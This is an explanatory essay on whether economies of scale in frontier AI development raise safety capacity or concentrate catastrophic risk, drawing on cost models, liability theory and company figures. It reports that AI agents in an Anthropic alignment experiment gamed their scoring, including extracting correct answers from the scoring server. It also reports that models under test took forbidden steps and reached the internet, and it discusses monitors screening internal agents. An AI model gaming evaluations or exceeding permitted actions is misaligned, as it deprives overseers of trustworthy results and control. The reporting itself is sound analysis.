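# Economies of scale and concentrated catastrophic risk in frontier AI development

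## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI development means building AI models at or near the highest current capability. Only a few companies do it, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, because each new model takes enormous computing power and scarce research staff. Larger companies can more easily afford both. Once a company has paid to build a model, it can serve each additional customer cheaply, and it can spread its research costs over everything it sells. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes significant barriers to entry for the most advanced models, and the paper *Concentrating Intelligence* identifies economies of scale that may make the industry more concentrated.

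Two claims bear on whether this growth makes AI safer. The first is that scale raises a developer's safety capacity, which is its ability to find and reduce dangers using its staff, computing power, money and access to models. The second is that scale concentrates catastrophic risk, making the chance of the worst harm depend on the decisions or failures of a few organisations or models.

Anthropic offers an example of safety capacity. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), drawing on the news agency AFP, reported that the company had moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards, and was adding six weeks of calibration before each new model went on to large-scale training. A company of fifty people could not reassign that many. Safety capacity differs from safety effort, which is the part of its resources that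 a developer actually spends on finding and reducing dangers. In one week of July 2026, 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to company figures in Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). This does not prove neglect, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large model. But an outsider who knows only that the whole budget has grown cannot tell whether the safety part has grown with it.

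Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and of the societies that govern it. The claim about concentration starts from this premise. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and doubts that good management and moderate caution will be enough. On either view, if the builders' choices matter that much and only a handful of companies make them, each bad choice has wider effects.

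Both claims can be true at once, because safety capacity mostly affects how likely a developer is to fail, while concentration mostly affects how much harm a failure does. Suppose ten small developers each have a 1% chance per year of a serious failure, and each failure does one unit of harm. Expected harm is then 0.1 units a year. If two large developers replace them, and better testing cuts the chance of failure to 0.5% each, the expected number of failures drops from 0.1 to 0.01 a year. But a failure at a large developer may do more harm, because more people and businesses depend on its models. If it does five times the harm, expected harm halves. If it does twenty times the harm, expected harm doubles, and the break-even point is ten times. Scale raises safety capacity and concentrates risk in all of these cases, so whether expected harm falls depends on the relative size of the two effects.

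So the question is about a net effect, and comparing average harm may not settle it, because a society could reasonably accept more small accidents to avoid one from which it would never recover. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* raises the possibility that competition will push developers to release unsafe models quickly, in which case having fewer developers might also reduce the pressure to rush.

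### Frontier developers and compute

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, computers process huge amounts of data and adjust the weights until the outputs improve. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished weights to answer a request. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term general-purpose AI for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing code to answering expert questions in science. Frontier developers build models of this kind.

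Compute is the computing power used to train models, run them and do research on them. According to estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 specialised chips over 90 to 100 days, and had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. By one estimate, running models took 44% of its compute, which left a little over half for training and experiments.

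Economies of scale depend partly on how a developer divides its compute between training and running models. The developer pays to train each model once, however many people use it, but the cost of running the model rises with every request. Bengio and colleagues report large recent gains from letting models use more compute while they work on an answer, which adds to running costs and can shift the balance away from training.

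Legislators have tried to define "frontier developer" in law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. An ordinary laptop would need about three million years to perform that many, based on a comparison in Transformer. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer. Illinois adopted the same thresholds in July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* judged that they probably cover only a handful of companies.

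The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations now misses some frontier models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less compute than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he also said reliance on the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic now favours a threshold ten times lower. California expected that the definitions might need updating, and from January 2027 the California Department of Technology must reassess them every year, as its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains. A definition based on capability avoids this problem by counting a company as a frontier developer if it trains AI models at or near the highest capability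 of the day, however much compute that takes.

### Catastrophic risk

California's law also puts figures on catastrophic risk. The term there means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Only three kinds of incident count:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
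- a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user

For an argument about costs, it matters more whether the developer could pay for the harm. Catastrophic risk in this economic sense is the chance of harm too large for the developer to pay for, up to harm to humanity as a whole. The threshold depends on the developer's wealth. A $1 billion claim could ruin a small start-up but would barely affect Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that even governments would lack the means to cover existential risks, which are those that threaten human survival.

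Evidence about how likely such harm is remains indirect. Dima mentions reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta since July 2026 that models under test took unplanned or forbidden steps. Some of the models reached the internet and entered websites, so far without major consequences. There is no long record of past catastrophes to count, so estimates of catastrophic risk rest on judgement about how failures like these could grow. California's legislators judged that the danger comes mainly from the most advanced models for now, but warned that models from smaller companies may pose it later. If they are right, the concentration of risk in a few companies could be partly temporary.

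### Economies of scale and how to measure them

A company has economies of scale when its cost rises less than in proportion to its output, so that the average cost of each unit falls as output grows. The scale measure puts a number on this:

scale measure = percentage rise in output ÷ percentage rise in cost

Hughes and Mester (2013), in *Who Said Large Banks Don't Experience Scale Economies?*, measure scale economies as the inverse of the elasticity of cost with respect to output. For small changes, this is the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in cost. If output rises by 10% and cost by 8%, the ratio is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. A value above 1 means economies of scale, and one below 1 means diseconomies, with average cost rising as output grows.

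These figures come from a hypothetical developer that spends $20 million a year on training and $80 million on running its model for customers. If output grows by 10%, the training bill stays at $20 million and the running bill rises to $88 million, so total cost rises from $100 million to $108 million. Average cost therefore falls by a little under 2%.

The measure describes a company at only one size. If this developer doubled its original output, it would spend $20 million on training and $160 million on running the model, and another 10% of output would then add 8.9% to cost. The measure would fall to about 1.13, because training would be a smaller share of the total cost and there would be less to gain from spreading it over more output. Actual developers' costs are more complicated, since they keep introducing new, more expensive models. The calculation also assumes that the company's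 recorded costs are complete, which they may not be.

### External harm and limited liability

External harm is harm that a company's activity does to other people and the company does not pay for. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, but the developer pays nothing unless a court makes it. Liability law exists partly to make those who cause such harm pay for it. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan summarise the established view that whenever an injurer can escape liability, some harm stays external and the injurer takes too little care.

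Limited liability means that a company's investors can lose no more than they put in, and the company itself can pay no more than it owns. If a developer with $20 billion of assets and no insurance has a one-in-a-thousand chance this year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million, but the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million. A $50 million precaution that removed the danger would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the developer.

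Shavell (1986) formalised this in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let x be the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss if an accident happens. The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral firm with assets y, smaller than L, instead minimises x + p(x)y, so it takes less care than is efficient. A firm with very few assets takes no care, and beyond that point care increases with assets. These results hold under strict liability, where the firm owes damages whenever it causes an accident. The shortfall is smaller under a negligence rule, because a firm that took due care owes nothing and so has a stronger reason to take it.

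Shavell's result favours large developers up to a point, since they have more to lose. But the damage they could do may also grow, and if L grows faster than y, the gap between them widens. Insurance covers only part of that gap. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and considers which AI companies could pay a claim of that size. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, while many start-ups plausibly could not, though the start-up figures are from mid-2025 and now out of date. Any loss greater than a developer's insurance and the assets it could be made to hand over, combined, is uninsured harm, which falls on the victims or the public.

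Trout does not think this is the main problem with developers' incentives. The simple model leaves out future profits and everything the people in charge value besides money. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against an accident, and gives more weight to other pressures, such as the race for market share. This seems a fair warning against inferring a developer's conduct from its balance sheet alone, but the gap in who pays remains.

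### Three reasons for low cost

A large developer may appear to have low costs because it is more efficient, because it takes more risk, or because others carry some of its costs. Its accounts alone may not show which. Suppose three developers all start from $100 million and report the same growth as in the example above, 10% more output for 8% more cost.

One of them really is more efficient. More customers share the same training bill, and nobody outside the company has lost anything.

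Another developer has let its safety testing fall behind its growth. If testing had kept pace, it would have cost $3 million more and total cost would have risen by 11%, giving a scale measure of 0.91 instead of 1.25. When a firm chooses to take a risk in this way, economists call it endogenous risk-taking. A developer can also do this without cutting anything, by attempting something more dangerous when a safeguard improves.

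The remaining developer has kept up its testing, but its growth has added $3 million a year of expected harm that it could never pay for. Counting that harm as a cost brings the measure back to 0.91. The developer receives an implicit subsidy, meaning that it gains from costs that others will probably bear. A company also receives an implicit subsidy when lenders charge it less because they expect the government to rescue it.

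In practice the reasons overlap, since a developer gains most from skipping a test when others would bear the harm from an accident. Distinguishing them still matters a great deal for policy. If a large developer's costs are low because it is efficient, splitting it up would waste resources that could have gone to safety, but if they are low because of risk or subsidy, the saving is part of the danger.

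Banking economists have had to tell these reasons apart. *The Future of Large Internationally Active Banks* (2015) records critics' argument that the largest banks owed their size to the expectation of a rescue rather than to efficiency. Hughes and Mester, among others, built cost models to test this claim. They had the accounts of hundreds of banks, including 842 for 2007 alone, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers.

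## Where economies of scale arise in frontier AI

A frontier developer can lower its average cost as it grows, mainly by spreading the cost of training over more users, adapting one model to many tasks, applying its research to more products, learning from the data users generate, and buying compute in bulk. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra analyse most of these in *Concentrating Intelligence*, their November 2024 revision of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*.

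Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three kinds. Pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data, is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular area of work, adds a smaller fixed cost for each area. Running the model costs comparatively little per request.

### Training one model for many users and tasks

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model and then $2 for every million tokens the model handles. A token is a unit of text a little shorter than a word. If customers use 100 trillion tokens, training adds $10 to the cost of each million, so the average cost is $12 per million tokens. If they use 1,000 trillion, training adds only $1, and the average falls to $3.

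With costs this simple, the scale measure is the average cost divided by the cost of one more unit. It is 12 ÷ 2 = 6 at the smaller size and 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 at the larger one. Most of the possible savings per unit have been made by then, and growing tenfold again would lower the average cost only from $3 to $2.10.

Outsiders know little about what training costs. The earlier version of Korinek and Vipra's paper put the cost of Google's Gemini at about $630 million, roughly three-quarters of it for compute. The later version gives $130 million for the compute used to train Gemini Ultra. Korinek and Vipra point out that such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

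Using one model for many tasks creates economies of scope, meaning that one company can make several products together for less than making them separately would cost. If a hospital group, a law firm and a software company each needed a model trained from scratch, training would cost $3 billion at the price above. One shared model, adapted three times at $20 million each, would cost $1.06 billion. Korinek and Vipra expect these economies to be very large, because the same model can edit text, plan a holiday, check computer code and give health advice. Customers often supply the data for adaptation, which lowers the developer's cost further.

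### Research, staff and data

Research has the same economics as training, because a discovery costs the same however widely the developer applies it. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and cuts the running cost from $2 to $1.80 per million tokens. A developer that processes 100 trillion tokens would save $20 million, while one that processes 1,000 trillion would save $200 million, so only the larger developer would recover the cost of the research. The saving is real because each answer takes less computing.

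More compute also speeds up research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that it lets a developer run more experiments in parallel and use more AI systems as researchers. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the company with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one. They add that researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and strong colleagues, so a new company often has to pay a premium to attract them. If researchers get more done in a large laboratory, that is an economy of scale, whereas the premium is mostly a transfer from the company to its staff.

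The advantage from user data appears weaker. Conversations with customers can help train later models, but Korinek and Vipra do not think they are the main source of better quality. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a company that is behind can gain more from extra data than the leader if the returns to additional data diminish quickly enough. Google, Meta and xAI can also train on material from their own platforms, such as YouTube, Facebook and X, but this benefit comes from owning a platform, and selling more AI does little to increase it. A platform that blocks other companies from collecting its data raises their costs without reducing anyone's use of resources.

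### Buying compute in bulk

A discount for a large customer may reflect a saving or only a stronger bargaining position. Suppose a data centre's chips cost their owner 90 cents an hour each, whether or not anyone uses them. If they are busy 60% of the time, each useful hour costs $1.50. A developer that needs chips day and night might keep them busy 90% of the time, which lowers the cost of a useful hour to $1 and lets the owner cut the price by 50 cents without reducing its profit on each one. But a developer with several possible suppliers could demand the same discount without using the chips any more fully, and the owner would accept a smaller profit. The developer's accounts would show the same discount in both cases, although only the busier chips save resources.

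Nvidia's profit margins have left chip buyers plenty to bargain over. *Concentrating Intelligence* cites an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Google avoids some of Nvidia's margin by designing its own chips. Part of the saving is a transfer from Nvidia, but Google also spreads the design cost over a very large number of chips, which is a real economy of scale.

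Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity, then spent more than that in the first half of 2026, according to figures from its draft IPO prospectus that thezvi quotes from the Wall Street Journal. It had agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, including $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. It cannot cancel most of these contracts. thezvi puts all its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported about $895 billion in future spending commitments from the November filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

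Anthropic must pay the three big cloud companies whether or not it uses the chips, so the contracts also shift the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to Anthropic. Part of any discount is therefore payment for taking on that risk. Some companies have already lost money this way. In December 2026, the Chinese-language news site 世界新聞網 reported that several AI companies had rented too many chips and were trying to resell the time, and that the price of multi-year leases had fallen sharply (*AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*). Anthropic had recently taken over spare capacity from SpaceXAI, presumably at a good price. If those chips would otherwise have stood idle, this was a real saving, and a resale market can offer the same saving to smaller developers.

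Long contracts also make economies of scale harder to measure. Once a developer has paid for a block of chips, each additional request costs it very little until those chips are fully used. During that time the developer appears to have large economies of scale, but much of the effect disappears when it has to sign the next contract.

A developer that grows faster than its contracts allow has the opposite problem. Fortune reported that Anthropic went from a profit in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. In the token example, suppose long contracts cover only 800 trillion of the 1,000 trillion tokens, and the developer runs the rest on short-term compute at $4 per million. Its average cost is then $3.40 per million tokens, but one more million costs $4. The scale measure is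 3.40 ÷ 4 = 0.85, so the developer has diseconomies of scale until cheaper capacity arrives.

### Rivalry and the rising fixed cost

So far the example has held the training cost fixed. Suppose instead that the developer has to raise its training budget from $1 billion to $10 billion to keep up with rivals as it grows from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Training again adds $10 to each million tokens, and the average cost returns to $12. Customers get a better model, but the tenfold growth has not made the developer's output cheaper, even though the scale measure is back at 6.

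The economist John Sutton explained this pattern in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money a company cannot recover by leaving the market. Sutton called some sunk costs exogenous because they depend on technology, such as the cost of the smallest factory that works efficiently. He called others endogenous because companies choose how much to spend to win customers, such as on advertising and research.

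The difference determines how many companies a growing market can support. In a simple version of the theory, N similar companies share a market with total sales S, and each earns S/N² before paying its fixed cost F. New companies enter until that profit only just covers the fixed cost:

S/N² = F, so N = √(S/F)

With sales of $100 billion and a fixed cost of $1 billion, a market has room for ten companies. If sales grow to $400 billion and the fixed cost stays the same, it has room for twenty.

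Now let each company choose the quality of its product, and let the fixed cost rise with quality u in proportion to u^β. Each company raises quality until one more dollar of spending brings in only one more dollar of profit. Together with free entry, this gives:

N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

The number of companies, N, does not depend on the size of the market. If doubling quality multiplies the fixed cost by eight, then β = 3 and N is about 3.2, so the market supports three companies whether sales are $100 billion or $400 billion. In the larger market, each company spends about four times as much. If improving quality costs less, β is lower and the market supports even fewer companies, because each has more reason to try to outspend the others.

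Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Where companies advertised heavily, even large markets remained concentrated. This result depends on customers broadly agreeing about what makes a product better. AI customers may disagree, since some will accept a weaker model for a lower price or to keep their data on their own computers. The market could then support more companies than the equation implies.

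Korinek and Vipra see a similar tendency in AI. They cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and argue that this rapidly reduces the number of developers a market of a given size can support. But the market is growing too, and they could not say whether it or compute spending would grow faster. As of November 2024, the high fixed cost had not yet kept out companies willing to pay it. Sixteen laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached third place on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding.

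But many of those companies may not have been recovering the cost of training. *Concentrating Intelligence* reports that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, because the leading models were such close substitutes. In the example, a price of $2 per million tokens would contribute nothing toward the $1 billion spent on training. The paper compares this with the early years of digital platforms, when heavy losses eventually drove out most competitors. Large technology companies had already hired away the founders and much of the staff of some smaller AI firms. The paper suggests that the rising cost of staying at the frontier was part of the reason.

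Endogenous sunk costs weaken the link between growth and safety capacity. If competition leads a developer to spend each increase in revenue on training, the developer can gain chips and researchers without having more money to spare.

### How far the advantage depends on compute

If large developers were ahead only because they could afford more compute, better algorithms, meaning better methods for designing and training models, should help smaller ones catch up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, researchers make such estimates by placing many models on one scale of capability, adding data on how much compute went into each, and using statistics to separate the gains from extra compute from the gains from better software.

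At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train this year would cost about $170 million next year and $28 million the year after, even if chips became no cheaper. A newcomer that waited a year and served 100 trillion tokens would have an average cost of about $3.70 per million tokens, close to the $3 of the original developer serving ten times as many. Scale therefore gives little lasting protection from competitors at any fixed level of capability, though at the frontier the leader can use the same improved methods to build a stronger model.

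The short lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is consistent with this account. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. These figures come from general benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

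A short lag leaves a developer less time to recover the cost of training. Suppose the developer in the example needs a year to sell 1,000 trillion tokens, but customers switch to a free rival after three months. It can then spread its $1 billion over only 250 trillion tokens, which raises the average cost from $3 to $6 per million tokens. The $6 figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because many customers will not switch that quickly and the developer can reuse some of its research in the next model.

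AI developers that are behind also depend on work that the leaders have paid for. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not learn from American companies. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American models, a method known as distillation, and can use techniques that American laboratories have already shown to work.

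Algorithms have dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of his comparisons. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than its o3 model, but scored 137 on the index, compared with o3's 149.

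Kaplan's explanation is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions. Large-scale reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing how well it predicts text. Reinforcement learning also needs compute, so the comparisons mainly show that the scale of pre-training is a poor guide to capability. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

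Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that giant training runs decide who leads. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that Anthropic said "most" models, so its largest may have needed more. Anthropic may also be unusual, since IT之家 reports that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data.

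A rough calculation suggests that such a run takes only a small part of the budget. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Ten runs of that size would cost $1.4 billion, less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing capacity in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest presumably went on running models and on research. The $1 billion "training cost" in the token example is therefore better understood as the whole fixed cost of producing a frontier model, including failed experiments.

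### Research compute as a source of better algorithms

The best outside evidence on how Anthropic makes algorithmic progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 staff members. As quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and it attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

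The finding about training compute concerns why progress sped up. Training compute could have kept growing at its old rate, and contributing to progress as it had before, without causing the speedup. The finding also doesn't cover the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments, which may be what lets it discover better algorithms.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this objection. When AI makes researchers more productive, they produce more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Allowing for that, Tadepalli reduces AI's own share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. The calculation uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

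software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. If AI quadruples the effective amount of labour, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast with the same research compute, and four times as fast if research compute quadruples too. A company that could afford the extra AI labour but not the extra compute would therefore progress about half as fast as one that could afford both.

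Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute partly from Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of what it did. METR had access to much better data and saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. But a company that spends billions of dollars on compute may face no shortage where a smaller one would. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers, so outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement.

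In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and compute only doubles the speed of progress, because the two exponents add up to 1. The model alone therefore does not imply that large developers have an advantage in research costs. The economy of scale comes from applying each discovery to all of a developer's output, as with the $100 million research project whose cost only the larger company could recover.

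Some discoveries also help developers more if they have larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model works on each input. In the example, this design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small over the few months between one company's measurements of its own progress. It could be much larger between companies whose training runs differ by a factor of thousands, in which case a small developer that copied the leader's algorithm would get only part of the benefit.

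## Whether larger developers can do more for safety

A developer that can afford more chips and researchers has more safety capacity, but that capacity protects people only if the developer uses it well. Suppose a developer could pay a hundred people to test its models (its capacity) but hires twenty (its effort). Its safety results are how much the testers' work reduces danger, for instance by finding and fixing faults before anyone gets hurt.

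Outsiders can judge capacity fairly easily from revenue and computing contracts. Effort is harder to judge, because companies publish little about how they divide their resources. Results are the hardest, since they consist mostly of accidents that never happen. It is tempting to take a large budget as a sign of a safe developer, but that conclusion depends on four claims:

- Much safety work is a fixed cost, so a larger developer can spread it over more output.
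- Large developers have inputs for safety work that smaller ones lack.
- They use those inputs for safety.
- The work reduces danger at least as fast as the developer's growth adds to it.

Whether developers use their inputs for safety depends mainly on incentives and competition. Evidence on the other claims is patchy, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which has published unusually detailed figures about its own operations.

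### Fixed costs and costs that grow with use

Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs the same whether a thousand people will use it or a hundred million. The number of users also has little effect on the cost of developing interpretability tools, which researchers use to study the calculations inside a model, or of designing the security that protects its weights from theft.

A filter against misuse has both a fixed cost and a cost that grows with use. The filter is an AI system, called a classifier, that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. After launching its Fable 5 model, Anthropic changed the biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests. Staff rewrote the rules on what to allow, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, prepared new training data, then retrained and retested the classifier. That work would have cost about the same with a tenth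 of the traffic, but the cost of running the classifier grows with the number of requests.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates the second kind of cost with an invented compute budget. A developer uses 19% of its compute to serve customers and 4% to run safeguard classifiers. When it moves compute from research to serving customers, those shares rise to 51% and 11%. In both cases, the classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does. A real developer's ratio could be very different, but classifier costs that grow with use are hard to avoid.

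Suppose safety work costs $50 million a year plus 10 cents to check each million tokens the model handles. A developer handling 100 trillion tokens a year would spend $60 million, or 60 cents per million tokens. One handling 1,000 trillion would spend $150 million, or 15 cents per million. Through economies of scale, the larger developer gets the same protection at a quarter of the unit cost. But two-thirds of its safety spending grows with use, and another tenfold growth would lower the unit cost only to 10.5 cents. If it kept its safety budget at $60 million, it could check only a tenth of its traffic.

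In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, Aditya Soni reported for Reuters. Automated monitors screened every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 21,000. Another monitor checks records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand for further analysis, according to Infobae. People reviewed only about 50 cases a week, according to a summary of the figures on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026).

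Such a small number of human reviews could mean that automation has greatly reduced the human work oversight requires, or that the oversight is weak, depending on how much the monitors miss. According to PyTorchKR, outsiders would need the monitors' detection rate on known misbehaviour and independent attempts to get past the monitors to check this.

Enforcing the rules also takes more work as the number of customers grows. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Software can make many of these decisions, but disputed cases and serious incidents still need staff. Even the fixed costs recur with each new model, because a developer cannot assume that earlier test results still apply.

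The claim about fixed costs is therefore largely right, and it matters most for small developers, which may be unable to afford the first $50 million. The advantage is much smaller between a large developer and an even larger one.

### Inputs that smaller developers lack

Anthropic has argued that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier AI systems. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, and usually only the developer can examine their weights or change their training. If AI agents can do safety research, a developer with more compute could also do more of it.

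In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on this, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The problem is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

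The weak supervisor was a small language model, and the student was a model about eight times as large. In the main task, the student had to learn which of two chatbot answers was better, although the supervisor's own judgements contained many mistakes. The researchers measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best score − supervisor's score)

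The best score is the one the student reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the best score is 80%, and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. They then set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work, each with an isolated workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting idea. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, and a server scored the predictions they submitted. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

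At that price, $1 million would buy more than 40,000 hours of agent work, so developers can clearly get some kinds of safety research done by spending money on compute. It is less clear how the agents compare with human researchers, because the agents worked many more hours and could invent new methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones.

The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking mathematics and 0.47 in checking computer code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 on the main task and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. The method improved the result by half a point,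 too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect their way of reading the large model's preferences was too simple, and they tested only one idea, so a better attempt might succeed.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right and told the student to choose it. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and saw which ones worked. Agents also recovered correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of this, though they caught and disqualified these entries. They concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

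Anthropic chose a problem that was unusually easy to automate, because a single number measured success. Most alignment problems have no such number, so a developer that bought 40,000 hours of agents' work on one of them might get many results and have no reliable way to tell which were sound.

The experiment is also weaker evidence for large developers than it first appears. Many universities and start-ups could afford $18,000, the two models in the main test were open-weight, the code is public, and outside customers could pay to use Claude Opus 4.6. The successful part of the work therefore didn't need a frontier developer's resources. The trial on Sonnet 4 did, and the method produced no measurable gain there. But a smaller organisation with the same promising result would have had no way to find out that the method might fail on a production model.

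This suggests that large developers' main advantage in safety research is access to the internals of frontier models and to the systems that train them. Compute helps, but researchers can do useful work with a modest amount. Access does not have to depend on size, since a developer could give outside evaluators the same access.

### How much compute goes to safety

From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to the company. In research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12%.

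Safety projects therefore relied on AI agents more than other research did. If agents directed a quarter of all research compute, safety received 4% of the rest. Agents cannot have directed more than half, because the safety work they directed would then have exceeded safety's entire 6% share of the total. A single week could easily be unusual, though, especially if a large training run started or finished during it.

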